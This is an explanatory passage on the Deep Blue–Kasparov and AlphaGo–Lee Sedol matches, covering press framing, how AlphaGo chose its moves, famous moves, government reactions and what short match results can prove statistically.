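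Kasparov also benefited from being presented as humanity's defender, at least until he lost. Before the rematch he told USA Today that people wanted to believe the world champion was protecting "the most sensitive area of our self esteem", and that superior brains kept humans in charge of the planet. A brand of chess computer bearing his name had sold more than 100,000 machines by the time of the first match. After his defeat he wrote that IBM owed another match to him "and all mankind". Other players sought the same role. Anatoly Karpov, the former champion, asked for a chance to uphold "the honor of mankind's chess players". When Vladimir Kramnik agreed in 2001 to play the program Deep Fritz, he said he wanted to prove that humans were "still worth something".

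The match gave newspapers and magazines a drama that people with no interest in chess could follow. The timing of their coverage shows how much it depended on the machine as a threat. Schaeffer and Plaat say that reporters treated Kasparov's win in game 1 rather casually, but that Deep Blue's win the next day set off an avalanche of coverage.

### What the frame left out

Bloomfield and Vurdubakis, who study technology and organisations at Lancaster University, examined the 1996 and 1997 matches as staged public events. They drew on newspaper reports, many of them British, as well as magazine articles, IBM's web pages and books by people on both sides. They asked how a chess match had come to look like a test of what it is to be human, and what that account had left out.

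Bloomfield and Vurdubakis give a mostly historical explanation for the unease in the coverage. René Descartes held that a machine in human form would always give itself away, because it could not reason or converse. A century later Julien Offray de La Mettrie argued that people and machines differ only in degree, and soon afterwards the Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, turned the question into public entertainment. A machine that plays good chess seems to cross a line that Western thinkers had drawn between people who act and objects that people use. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis explain why so many reporters wrote of monsters with an idea from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, that people call things monstrous when they do not fit accepted categories. They call the unease "displacement anxiety", after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who thought people's great fear of intelligent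 machines was of being replaced by them.

They found more anxiety than celebration in the coverage. This is an impression, because they chose their examples and did not count articles, but Schaeffer and Plaat left New York with the same impression.

People made some of the decisions that readers would credit to the machine. Operators made decisions about draws, grandmasters worked on the program's openings, and the program was changed between games. Reporters mentioned many of these episodes without letting them change the story. They blamed misplaced pieces on operator error, which fitted the belief that people make mistakes and machines do not. When Deep Blue crashed in 1996, the Guardian's chess correspondent joked that it was suffering from stress. Many published pictures cropped out the operator, whose job a New York Times writer had described in 1990 as "largely secretarial".

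Bloomfield and Vurdubakis call this hidden work the "human supplement". The term comes from the philosopher Jacques Derrida, who argued that if something supposedly complete needs a supplement, it was not complete. Deep Blue needed its people in this sense. Kasparov relied on machines too, in his preparation and perhaps in trusting Deep Blue's calculation when he resigned game 2. On this view, neither player was purely human or purely machine, and what Bloomfield and Vurdubakis call Deep Blue's intelligence depended on its operators' abilities as well as on the computer.

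They also cite Hsu's book, which suggests that the frame affected later games. Kramnik and Kasparov afterwards only drew matches against programs that most commentators thought were weaker than the two players. Hsu suspected that the pressure not to lose to a computer had overwhelmed them. If he was right, the frame affected the chess as well as the reports, but his hunch is the only evidence.

Bloomfield and Vurdubakis are right about the reporting, but their claim about intelligence goes too far. The operators made few decisions during play, and one of the best documented, refusing a draw in 1996, hurt Deep Blue, which went on to lose. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Bloomfield and Vurdubakis quote and dispute, pointed out that Kasparov's teachers had trained him too, and nobody says that they beat Deep Blue in 1996. Nobody has shown that a person chose Deep Blue's moves during a game,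 beyond the openings that people had prepared for it. The question of credit remains, and Halfhill (1997) raised it at the time in *Searching for Deep Blue*, an article for the computer magazine BYTE, asking whether a computer had beaten Kasparov or "a team of engineers and grand masters".

### "Just brute force"

Other commentators went to the opposite extreme and said the victory meant nothing because Deep Blue only calculated. This is an example of the *AI effect*, the habit of concluding, once a machine can do a task, that the task never needed intelligence.

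In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess by being good at chess alone. It would need general intelligence, and might decline a game, saying it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In 1996 he gave up chess as a sign of thought and turned to music and literature, which he said had emotional depths that chess lacked. He told the New York Times that it would be "a terrible thing" if a computer created them at an artistic level.

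IBM encouraged people to think of Deep Blue as a mere calculator. Hoane said that it was "not an artificial intelligence project in any way" and that it played "through sheer speed of calculation". In *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, the philosopher Tim van Gelder called this IBM's "counter-hype", which presented Deep Blue as a "harmless idiot-savant". Bill Gates also repeated this view. It suited IBM, which sold the same line of computers to businesses, because customers could admire the machine without fearing it.

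The brute-force explanation was only partly true, since the team had worked harder on the program's chess knowledge than on its speed. Herbert Simon thought that IBM talked too much about calculation and too little about that knowledge. IBM's *Deep Blue*, a page in its corporate history, still credits the win to "brute force computing power", but also presents it as a sign of a future in which computers could "simulate human thinking".

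Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who had told his students in 1996 that computers were many years from challenging the best players, gave the best reply to the "brute force" argument. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) agreed that Deep Blue was not really intelligent, but because it was too narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. He thought it was a mistake to complain that it searched "blindly", because any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, just as no single neuron understands chess.

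McDermott also distrusted people's reports of how they think. He imagined a grandmaster whose skill comes largely from comparing the position on the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. The grandmaster is unaware of the comparisons, so the right idea "just occurs", and we call that insight. If a computer made the same comparisons, we would see it working through them and call it blind. He was willing to call Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent. He wrote that saying it did not really think about chess was like saying an aeroplane does not really fly because it does not flap its wings.

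In MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* (2007), Dennett asked whether the match had shown that machines could think as well as the cleverest people, or that chess was not such a deep game. The second answer did correct the newspaper coverage, since skill at chess turned out not to bring other abilities with it. People who had thought it would were right to change their minds.

But many of them immediately chose another test. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued in 1998 that chess was too easy because in principle it reduces to mathematical operations. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* summarises his alternative, that a genuinely intelligent computer would be able to create, for instance by writing fiction. Such a test has the same problem as chess, because its author has to explain why only an intelligent machine could pass it, and the fact that no machine has passed it yet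 is not an explanation. Hofstadter later revised his view of what machines could not do. In a passage that readers discuss in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he says he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals run in only one direction, and that his surprise shows he was naive.

Hofstadter also objected that Deep Blue did not explain human thought, which was what he wanted from AI. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, an extract from a 2013 profile, quotes him on the machine: "Does that tell you something about how we play chess? No." By that measure, Deep Blue failed regardless of whether it beat Kasparov.

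### How Kasparov changed his account

Kasparov's first account was *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, an essay for Time the month after the 1996 match. In game 1, Deep Blue had offered him a pawn for no visible gain, and he thought no computer would make such a long-term sacrifice. He wrote that he could feel and even smell "a new kind of intelligence across the table". He later learned that the machine had calculated every line up to the point, six moves on, where it won the pawn back, so by its calculations the move was not a sacrifice.

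The discovery reassured him. For the rest of that match he avoided giving the computer a concrete goal to calculate towards, and it played aimlessly. He left open whether a move is intelligent if a machine makes it for different reasons than a person would. He guessed that he had "a few years left", but he had little more than one.

In 1997 his first reaction to game 2 was similar, but this time he had no explanation to calm him, because IBM had not given him the printouts. At the press conference after the last game, he said that he was a human being and was afraid when he saw something well beyond his understanding. He also promised to tear the machine "to pieces" in a fair contest. Before the match he had spoken for the human brain, but afterwards, according to the AFP report in the Taipei Times, he argued that the match showed only that one man had "cracked under pressure". Within two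 weeks, in his second Time essay, he was speaking for mankind again, and he thought the play in game 2 might deserve a Nobel Prize.

Over the twenty years after his defeat, Kasparov came to see Deep Blue as less impressive. In his 2010 New York Review of Books essay, *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he wrote that AI researchers had been pleased by the result but dismayed by the method, because their predecessors had dreamed of a computer that played with human creativity and intuition. After AlphaGo's win in 2016, he said it had been possible to beat the world chess champion while "barely scratching the surface" of artificial intelligence. In his 2017 book *Deep Thinking*, as quoted in The Forward's *20 Years Ago, Deep Blue Beat Garry Kasparov*, he described having been "in shock, exhausted, and bitter" about events on and off the board.

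Kasparov's account became more accurate with hindsight, and the new version also suited him. In 1997 the idea that the machine had a "human sense of danger" helped explain how he could lose and fed his suspicion that a human was involved. Twenty years later, a program on an ordinary computer could beat any grandmaster, so he had no reason to be ashamed of having lost to a machine.

In 2026 Kasparov gave the Washington Post an interview about AI in general. Friedel, who was on Kasparov's team in 1997, reprints parts of it with his own comments in *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (2026). Kasparov says that computation and chess turned out to be easy for machines, while walking and recognising faces, which toddlers do without effort, are very hard to automate. He now sees the danger in people, who "still have a monopoly on evil", and says machines amplify both good and bad. The Greek news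 site Skai.gr, in *Ο Γκάρι Κασπάροφ για όσα δεν καταλαβαίνουν οι οραματιστές της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* (2026), reported his view that AI is an excellent tool, not a superintelligence that will replace people.

That September, in *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI*, Kasparov (2026) took up Newsweek's phrase about the brain's last stand and joked that "the brain in question was mine". He called himself the first knowledge worker to lose his job to a machine in the AI era, but he did not lose his job. The 1997 match was not for the title, and he remained world champion until another person, Kramnik, beat him in 2000.

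## What happened when AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, and how was it understood?

After 1997, researchers who wanted a harder test than chess turned to Go, which people have played in East Asia for some 3,000 years. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A player who completely surrounds a group of the opponent's stones removes it from the board, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. White gets a few extra points, called komi, to compensate for moving second.

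In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, by four games to one. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought two years earlier, built AlphaGo. Most experts had expected this to take at least another five years, and many had said ten.

### Why the chess method failed at Go

Go was hard for computers partly because of its size. A Go position offers about 250 legal moves, against about 30 in chess. Google DeepMind's project page, *AlphaGo*, gives the number of possible positions as 10^170. Deep Blue examined 23 billion positions in three minutes, enough to search 12 plies in chess but only about eight in Go. Even with perfect move ordering, alpha-beta pruning must examine about 2 × 250^4, or 8 billion, positions to search eight plies of Go, and 2 trillion to search ten.

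Searching eight plies ahead would still have been useful if a program could judge which player stood better at the end, but nobody knew how to write an evaluation function for Go. Shannon's formula for chess starts by counting pieces, but Go stones are all alike. A stone's value depends on its neighbours, on stones across the board and on fights that may take fifty moves to settle. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the principles of Go were "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess" and that a programmer would have to formalise them or write a program that learned.

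Go programs written in the style of chess engines stayed at the level of a middling amateur. The first large improvement came in 2006 from *Monte Carlo tree search*, which does not use an evaluation function. The program plays a position out to the end many times with more or less random moves, takes the share of games won as the score, and then spends more of its playouts on the moves that have done well so far. Aske Plaat, who had reported on the Deep Blue match with Jonathan Schaeffer, belonged to a generation of programmers brought up on minimax, which tries every move in case a quiet one turns out to matter. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) describes the surprise of finding that random sampling, which deliberately leaves moves out, worked much better in Go. Programs using it reached strong amateur level and then stopped improving. They beat leading professionals only with a handicap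 of four or five stones placed on the board before the game began.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind described AlphaGo in a January 2016 Nature paper by David Silver, Aja Huang and colleagues. The program kept the Monte Carlo tree search used by earlier Go programs and added neural networks to suggest moves worth examining and estimate who was winning.

DeepMind first trained a *policy network*, which takes a board position and gives every possible move a probability. Training took about three weeks and used 28 million positions from human games, adjusting the network's weights to give high probability to the move the human player had chosen. On positions it had not seen, the move it rated most probable matched the human's 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier program. The positions came from 160,000 games on an internet Go server, where most of the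 players were strong amateurs, although Plaat calls them grandmaster games.

DeepMind then improved a copy of this network by *self-play*, or training a program on games against itself. After each game, the training procedure made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely, a method called reinforcement learning. The opponents were earlier versions of the same network. According to *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017), DeepMind started with only the imitating network as an opponent and added others as training went on. The training took one day and about 1.3 million games. DeepMind tested both networks against Pachi, a good Monte Carlo program, by having them play the move they rated highest, without any search. The imitating network won 11 per cent of its games, and the network trained by self-play won 85 per cent.

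The *value network* takes a position and returns one number, its estimate of who will win. Go programmers had been unable to solve this problem. DeepMind trained the network on 30 million positions generated by self-play, each from a different game. When the team had used many positions from one game, the network memorised the result instead of learning to judge positions. Training took a week on 50 graphics processors (GPUs).

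During a game, the search combined the networks. Starting from the current position, AlphaGo followed a line of moves downwards, at each step taking the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + 5 · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average result of the lines tried so far through that move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P(a) is the policy network's probability for the move, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the number of times the search has visited the position. At the end of each line, AlphaGo scored the new position by averaging two scores. One came from the value network. The other came from quickly playing the game to the end with a small, crude policy. This policy matched human moves only 24 per cent of the time, but it took two millionths of a second a move, 1,500 times faster than the large policy network. AlphaGo then used the combined score to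 update the averages along the line. When time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often.

Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. Move A has a probability of 0.4, and the search has tried it 80 times with an average result of 0.1. Its total is 0.1 + 5 × 0.4 × 10/81, or about 0.35. Move B has a probability of only 0.05, but the search has tried it just three times, with an average of 0.2. Its total is 0.2 + 5 × 0.05 × 10/4, or about 0.83, so the search tries B next. It will visit B more if B keeps doing well and drop it if its average falls. An untried move with a probability of one in 10,000 would get a bonus of only 0.005, so the search would ignore it as long as any likelier move looked promising. But after a million visits to the position, the bonus would reach 0.5, and the search would try the move.

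The network trained by self-play was a much stronger player than the one trained to imitate humans, but AlphaGo played better when its search used the imitating network's move probabilities. DeepMind attributed this to humans choosing from a wider range of good moves, whereas the stronger network put nearly all its probability on a single move. Plaat still finds the result surprising and thinks nobody fully understands it.

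AlphaGo examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Deep Blue averaged some 2,000 times as many in 1997. AlphaGo still used a lot of hardware. The single-computer version ran on 48 ordinary processors and 8 GPUs and won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A version spread over many computers used 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs. Plaat estimates that it was around 200 Elo points stronger, so it would be expected to win about three games in four against the single-computer version. In Seoul, AlphaGo ran on 48 tensor processing units, chips that Google had designed for neural networks. The press often repeated a larger figure of 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, which was the biggest set-up DeepMind had tested for the Nature paper.

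Some specialists saw little new in AlphaGo's ideas. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* judged that the algorithms contained no "genuinely novel insights or breakthroughs" and credited old methods and superb engineering. Plaat agrees that no single advance explained AlphaGo's success. Neural networks, self-play and Monte Carlo search were indeed all years old, but AlphaGo learned the first evaluation function for Go that was good enough to guide a search.

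### From Fan Hui to Lee Sedol

AlphaGo's first professional opponent was Fan Hui, the European champion. He lost all five formal games at DeepMind's London office in October 2015, but won two of five faster, informal games. No program had previously beaten a professional on a full-size board without a handicap. DeepMind kept the result secret until the Nature paper came out on 27 January 2016. Fan described the program as "very strong and stable, it seems like a wall".

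Fan was a 2-dan professional ranked 633rd in the world. Lee was 9 dan, the highest rank, and had won 18 international titles. Professionals who studied the London games found mistakes in AlphaGo's play. According to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, Schaeffer and the Go programmer David Fotland still expected Lee to win. Schaeffer compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy who lacked experience. Lee predicted he would win by a landslide.

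The experts were judging the October version of AlphaGo, but by March DeepMind had improved its networks, search and hardware. In DeepMind's own tests, the new version won more than half its games against the October version, even when the older program started with a handicap of three or four stones. DeepMind warned that ratings based on games between its own programs should be treated with caution, but a gap that large reflected a real improvement.

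The match took place at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. Each player had two hours per game, then three 60-second countdown periods. Google put up a prize of $1 million, which DeepMind gave to charities when AlphaGo won. Lee received $170,000. Aja Huang, a member of the AlphaGo team and a strong amateur, sat opposite Lee and placed the program's stones. Every game ended in a resignation.

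| Game | Date | White | Moves | Winner | Score (Lee–AlphaGo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | AlphaGo | 186 | AlphaGo | 0–1 |
| 2 | 10 March | Lee | 211 | AlphaGo | 0–2 |
| 3 | 12 March | AlphaGo | 176 | AlphaGo | 0–3 |
| 4 | 13 March | Lee | 180 | Lee | 1–3 |
| 5 | 15 March | AlphaGo | 280 | AlphaGo | 1–4 |

In game 1 Lee tried an odd early move to test the program, and AlphaGo answered it well. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* notes that AlphaGo started a fight early and played much more aggressively than it had against Fan. Lee resigned with almost half an hour left on his clock. In game 3 he opened strongly and attacked hard, but gained too little. Two commentators, An Younggil and David Ormerod, concluded that AlphaGo was stronger than any known human player. The game 3 win gave AlphaGo the match, but the players had agreed to complete all five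 games.

Game 5 was the closest. Lee had asked to play Black because he thought AlphaGo was stronger with White, so beating it would be worth more. AlphaGo went wrong around move 48. The American professional Michael Redmond suspected that it had missed a sequence that people learn to recognise as a pattern but that takes a long time to work out from scratch. AlphaGo recovered slowly and won the endgame.

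Spectators misread some of AlphaGo's late-game moves, which seemed to give away points. DeepMind had trained it to win regardless of margin, so it would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20 points.

### Move 37 and move 78

The most famous move of the match was the 37th of game 2. Lee had a white stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge, and AlphaGo placed a black stone diagonally next to it, on the fifth line. Go players call this a shoulder hit and use it to press a stone down towards the edge. They normally play it on the fourth line, against a stone on the third, because on the fifth line it seems to give the opponent too much territory along the side. Commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, and Lee took unusually long to reply. Redmond called it creative and unique.

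In its summary of the match, Google wrote that the move had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". The number came from a network trained to predict human moves, so it is an estimate of how likely a strong player like those in the training data would be to choose that point. It does not measure how good the move was or how hard it was to find. Google DeepMind's project page is less clear, giving the figure as the move's chance "of being used".

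Move 37 was remarkable because it was both unlikely and good. Its rarity alone means very little. There were 325 empty points on the board, so a random player would have chosen this one about once in 325 tries. The network's estimate of the chance that a human would play it was some 30 times lower than that, but it must have given similar odds to many other points, most of them useless. The search showed that the move was good. AlphaGo started from the network's low estimate, which was based on human habits, and ranked the move above the alternatives after examining its consequences.

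It is less clear that move 37 won the game. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, called it decisive in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), written for the tenth anniversary, saying that the stone was in exactly the right place a hundred or so moves later. An Younggil, a professional who analysed the game at the time, admired Lee's answer to the move and thought that the lead changed hands several times before the endgame. Another professional, Yoo Changhyuk, blamed the defeat on Lee's mistakes in the countdown periods. Hassabis's report on the day, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), mentioned "a number of creative moves" but did not single out move 37.

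In game 4, AlphaGo had built up a large area in the centre, and commentators had begun to think Lee's position was lost. At move 78, Lee wedged a white stone between black ones in the middle of the board. Gu Li, a Chinese 9-dan professional commenting on the game, had not foreseen it and called it a "divine move". AlphaGo replied badly but still estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent. That estimate did not collapse until move 87, and AlphaGo then played a run of very poor moves. It resigned when its estimate fell below 20 per cent.

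Google put the odds of Lee's move at one in 10,000, the same as for move 37, which helps to explain the program's failure. AlphaGo's search visited the current position millions of times, enough to try even very unlikely moves. Replies several moves ahead got only a small share of those visits, so the search had probably barely examined the wedge before Lee played it. Ormerod gave much the same explanation at the time. He also recognised the bad moves that followed as typical of Monte Carlo programs, which tend to play strangely once every line looks lost.

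Google DeepMind's page calls the move inventive and repeats its nickname, "God's Touch". But in 2019, the year he retired, Lee said that the move should not have worked and that he had won because of a bug in the program.

### Master and Ke Jie

On 29 December 2016 an unknown player called Magister, soon renamed Master, appeared on a Go server where professionals practise. By 4 January it had won 60 games in a row, mostly at a fast pace, against many of the best players in the world. DeepMind then revealed that Master was a new version of AlphaGo. In an essay on machine intelligence, James Bridle quotes one player who said this was how he imagined games "from far in the future". Another felt that an "alien intelligence" had landed among them.

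Master's last opponent was Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world, at Wuzhen in China in May 2017. During the Seoul match, Ke had at first said that he would beat AlphaGo but would not play it for fear that it would copy his style. He lost all three games. His half-point loss in the first, the smallest possible margin, does not show that he came close, because AlphaGo was not designed to maximize its margin. Master ran on a single machine with four of Google's chips.

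DeepMind then stopped using human games for training. AlphaGo Zero, published later in 2017, started from random play and learned only by self-play. According to Plaat, after 36 hours of training it overtook the version that had beaten Lee, which had trained for months. Hassabis says a further program, AlphaZero, mastered chess within hours, starting from only the rules. People still designed the networks and the training, but they no longer supplied examples of good play.

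### Lee, DeepMind and the press

Lee apologised to the public after game 3 settled the match, saying he had "misjudged the capabilities of AlphaGo and felt powerless". But he insisted that the defeat was his own and "not a defeat of mankind". Kasparov, by contrast, had claimed to speak for mankind, a role that would have made Lee's loss look grander.

Much of the Western press treated Lee as a representative of humanity. Slate's *Be Like Lee* (2016) described the first three games as a "story of machine victorious over man" that recalled Kasparov's defeat. It said that AlphaGo had "bludgeoned" Lee with calculating efficiency, a description that fits Deep Blue better, since AlphaGo examined 2,000 times fewer positions a second. The Next Web's *AlphaGo's victory means the world is about to change* (2016), published the day Lee won a game, called his win somewhat hollow because AlphaGo had already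 won the match. It also reminded readers that machines had beaten "us mere mortals" at chess. Other headlines were more exact, such as Fortune's *Google's Go Computer Beats Top-Ranked Human* (Morris, 2016), which named the company, the game and a single human opponent.

Ken Jennings, the quiz champion who lost to IBM's Watson computer on the television show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, wrote about Lee as someone who had also been beaten by a machine. He described how lonely it is to face an opponent that cannot become overconfident or intimidated, and asked what would happen when tens of millions of people, not just a few champions, no longer felt needed.

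DeepMind told a gentler story. Google's summary of the match acknowledged that people had billed it as man against machine, but called AlphaGo "a human achievement" and said that Lee and the team had pushed each other towards new ideas. Beauty was a recurring theme. Hassabis's daily reports quoted Redmond on the "great beauty" of AlphaGo's opening in game 2, and Chris Garlock, the other English-language commentator, who called the match "a gift to Go". Google DeepMind's page quotes Lee's reaction to one of the moves: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." These people may all have been sincere, but DeepMind selected the quotations. Google's summary says the company hoped to use the same methods on other problems, and people are more likely to welcome those methods if they see AlphaGo as a partner rather than a conqueror.

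In *Deep new*, the media scholar Paolo Bory (2019) compared this publicity with IBM's and argued that the two companies used the same kind of spectacle to promote different ideas of AI. Drawing on newspapers, specialist magazines, biographical books, live broadcasts and the main documentaries about the matches, he found that IBM and the broadcasters presented Deep Blue as an obscure, humanlike opponent whose power lay in its hardware, and the match as a struggle with humankind. DeepMind and the media presented AlphaGo as transparent software that was unlike a human, and the match as a fruitful cooperation. Bory argues that appeals to beauty and trust can affect how people accept AI in everyday life.

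His contrast holds for the general tone, but the record is more mixed. IBM had publicly rejected the human-versus-machine frame in 1996, much as Google did twenty years later. On the Chinese social network Weibo, the hashtag for the Seoul match, "Man vs. Machine Go Showdown", drew 200 million page views. DeepMind was more open than IBM, since it published its method before the match while IBM withheld its logs until afterwards. But publishing a method does not make individual moves easy to understand. Contrary to DeepMind's publicity, Bridle claims that people can follow Deep Blue's reasoning while AlphaGo's remains unknowable and therefore alien. That is also an overstatement, because AlphaGo's search records which lines it tried and how they scored, although nobody can readily explain why the value network gave a position a particular number.

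For *Us vs. Them* (2017), a paper presented at a conference on human–computer interaction, Changhoon Oh and colleagues interviewed 22 people in South Korea about how their view of AI had changed as they followed the games. The participants tacitly treated AlphaGo as an "other", comparable to a human being, and feared that it might come to threaten their existence. Oh and colleagues describe the relationship as confrontational. The sample is too small to show how common this feeling was, but at least some Koreans came away with a very different story from the cooperative one that DeepMind was telling.

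People outside Korea also described AlphaGo as if it were a person. *Anthropomorphizing AlphaGo*, by Nathaniel Ming Curran, Jingyi Sun and Joo-Wha Hong, is a content analysis of how the Chinese and American press covered the program. Korean officials did the same after the match, when the Korea Baduk Association, which governs professional Go in the country, awarded AlphaGo an honorary 9-dan rank for its "sincere efforts" to master the game.

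The match drew a very large audience, though its exact size is unknown. About 60 million people in China followed the first game, and the English-language stream peaked at just under 100,000 viewers, according to the British Go Association. Google DeepMind now says that over 200 million people watched the match. That may be right, but Google's 2016 summary gave only "tens of millions" of viewers in China, and its only figure of 200 million was for page views on Weibo.

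### How governments reacted

On 17 March 2016, two days after the last game, the South Korean government announced that it would invest 1 trillion won, about $860 million, in AI research over five years. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have had its "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. Officials had probably been preparing parts of the programme already, since one of that size takes more than two days to plan, but the match created public support for it.

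The Chinese Go Association and the sports authorities of Zhejiang province held the Wuzhen event together with Google, whose search engine had left mainland China in 2010 over censorship. Google hoped the event would improve its standing with the government. Shortly before Ke's first game, Chinese authorities ordered websites in the country not to stream it live, according to a copy of the order published by the website China Digital Times. State television did not show the game either, though Chinese media could report the results. The government gave no reason. It may have wanted to deny Google the publicity, or to avoid a live broadcast of a Chinese champion losing to a foreign program. The match against Lee, a South Korean, had been shown in China without difficulty.

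Two months after Ke's defeat, in July 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese technology companies and former head of Google's business in China, argued in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018) that AlphaGo had been China's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite of 1957 that frightened the United States into the space race. Two professors who had advised the government on the plan told The New York Times in 2017 that the win over Lee Sedol had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians.

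The professors' account is the best evidence for the claim, because they were close to the decision, but it concerns the match in Seoul. The case for the Wuzhen match is weak, because two months is a short time in which to write a national strategy, and a broadcast that the government suppressed cannot have roused the nation as Sputnik did. Chinese policy on AI was also older than either match. The State Council's "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015 listed AI among the fields it would promote, three months before AlphaGo played Fan Hui. The games probably raised the priority of a field that the government already planned to promote. Kai-Fu Lee also had a financial interest in the more dramatic version, because he invested in Chinese AI companies and a race between nations makes them more important.

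### The tenth anniversary

DeepMind marked the match's tenth anniversary on 10 March 2026, ten years after game 2, in which AlphaGo played move 37. Hassabis wrote that the match had begun the modern era of AI and that the "creative spark" of move 37 had led to breakthroughs in science. He listed the company's later systems for predicting protein shapes, proving mathematical statements and finding faster algorithms. He wrote that the move had not shown true invention, which would require an AI to create a game "as deep and elegant, and as worthy of study as Go", and not merely to find a new strategy in an existing one.

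His 2026 essay has a different emphasis from Google's 2016 summary, which called AlphaGo a human achievement and a small step, and credited Lee with bringing out the best in it. The essay does not mention the game Lee won or the move that won it.

In a statement for the essay, Lee called AlphaGo a "roadmap from the future" that had sent humanity a clear signal about how the world would change. In April he and Hassabis met again at a Google event in Seoul, where Hassabis gave him a plaque of appreciation (The Korea Times, *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match*, 2026). Lee was by then teaching at a science and technology university in Ulsan.

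## Were these matches defeats of humanity by machines?

When Lee Sedol said that he had lost and mankind had not, he drew a distinction that most of the coverage ignored. A headline about a machine beating humanity can mean any of four things:

- Kasparov or Lee lost a particular match.
- The program that won was a stronger player than the best human.
- No human can beat machines at the game any more.
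- Machines have surpassed human intelligence.

Nobody disputes that Kasparov and Lee lost. Kasparov complained about the conditions in New York, but he had accepted them beforehand, and he resigned both games he lost. The other claims go well beyond the match scores, and each needs its own evidence.

### What a short match can show

Deep Blue scored 3½ points out of 6, or 58 per cent. Under the Elo formula, that is the expected score for a player rated about 58 points above their opponent (400 × log₁₀(0.583/0.417)). This is a small lead, and luck could easily have produced it. If two equally strong players draw half their games, each has about a 39 per cent chance of winning a six-game match.

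With that share of draws, the six-game score is consistent, at the usual 95 per cent level, with Deep Blue being anywhere from some 150 rating points weaker than Kasparov to more than 300 points stronger. The two sides would have had to play about 70 games to distinguish a 58-point lead from luck. Kasparov had asked for a rematch of ten games.

Deep Blue's other results add little evidence. Hartmann (2008), in *Garry Kasparov Is a Cyborg, or What ChessBase Teaches Us about Technology*, notes that it played only a handful of games against limited competition before IBM retired it. Adding the 1996 match would put Kasparov ahead by 6½–5½ over twelve games, but the IBM team rebuilt the machine between the two matches, so he did not face the same opponent in both.

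Chabris (2002) took much the same view in *A Match for All Seasons*, a review of Hsu's book for the Wall Street Journal. Chabris, a psychologist and chess master, had sat in Deep Blue's control room throughout the 1997 match. He reported that nobody there interfered with its moves, and he thought it had won fairly. But he wrote that many people regarded the result as a fluke because a one-game margin "is not definitive". Without a rematch, nobody could find out whether human players would adapt to the machine's style.

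In 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in Bahrain. He took an early lead, then lost one game through a terrible blunder and another by resigning a position he could have drawn, as Kasparov had done in New York. Experts still thought Kramnik was the stronger player. In 2003 Kasparov drew a match with the program Deep Junior. The best program and the best human were probably about level in 1997 and for several years afterward.

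Luck plays an even larger part in games with dice. In July 1979 a backgammon program by Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, beat the new world champion, Luigi Villa, by 7 points to 1 in Monte Carlo. It was the first program to beat a reigning world champion at any board game. Berliner then analysed the games and concluded that Villa had played better but the program had rolled better dice. More games reduce the effect of luck. In the early 1990s TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro of IBM, lost a 40-game series to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. That result is far better evidence that TD-Gammon played at a champion's level than the 7–1 win was for Berliner's program.

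The Go match in Seoul was also too short to prove that the program was stronger than the best human. AlphaGo's 4–1 win suggests a lead of about 240 Elo points, but if it and Lee had been equally strong, it would still have won at least four of the five games 19 per cent of the time (in six of the 32 equally likely sequences of wins and losses). Lee was also not the top-ranked player in the world.

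The games that followed settled the question. Over the New Year of 2017, AlphaGo's successor Master won sixty games in a row. Against equal opponents, the chance of doing that is about one in a billion billion. Even a player who won 95 per cent of the time would do so only about once in 22 attempts, so Master was probably at least 500 Elo points stronger than its average opponent. Most of those games were fast, which favours a computer, but Master also won all three of its slower games against Ke Jie. About a year later, Facebook's program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. It ran on a single graphics processor, and the professionals could think for as long as they liked. Against equal opponents, a player would win all 20 games about once in a million tries.

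### Were the conditions fair?

A score also depends on the conditions of play. The game AI paper *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) lists seven ways a contest between a person and a program can be unequal. The two may differ in the information they receive about the game, how they can act on it, how much they have played, what they can look up, and how much computing power they have. Only the person gets tired or frightened. The last difference is knowledge from ordinary life, which usually favours people, who already know that coins are worth collecting and dragons are best avoided.

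Kasparov had a good case that the two sides could not prepare equally. The IBM team could study games from his whole career, while he had no recent games by Deep Blue. The team prepared most thoroughly for the openings they expected him to play, but he avoided his usual openings in 1997, so none of that special preparation came up. Lee was only slightly better off, since he could study AlphaGo's published games against Fan Hui, which a much weaker version had played.

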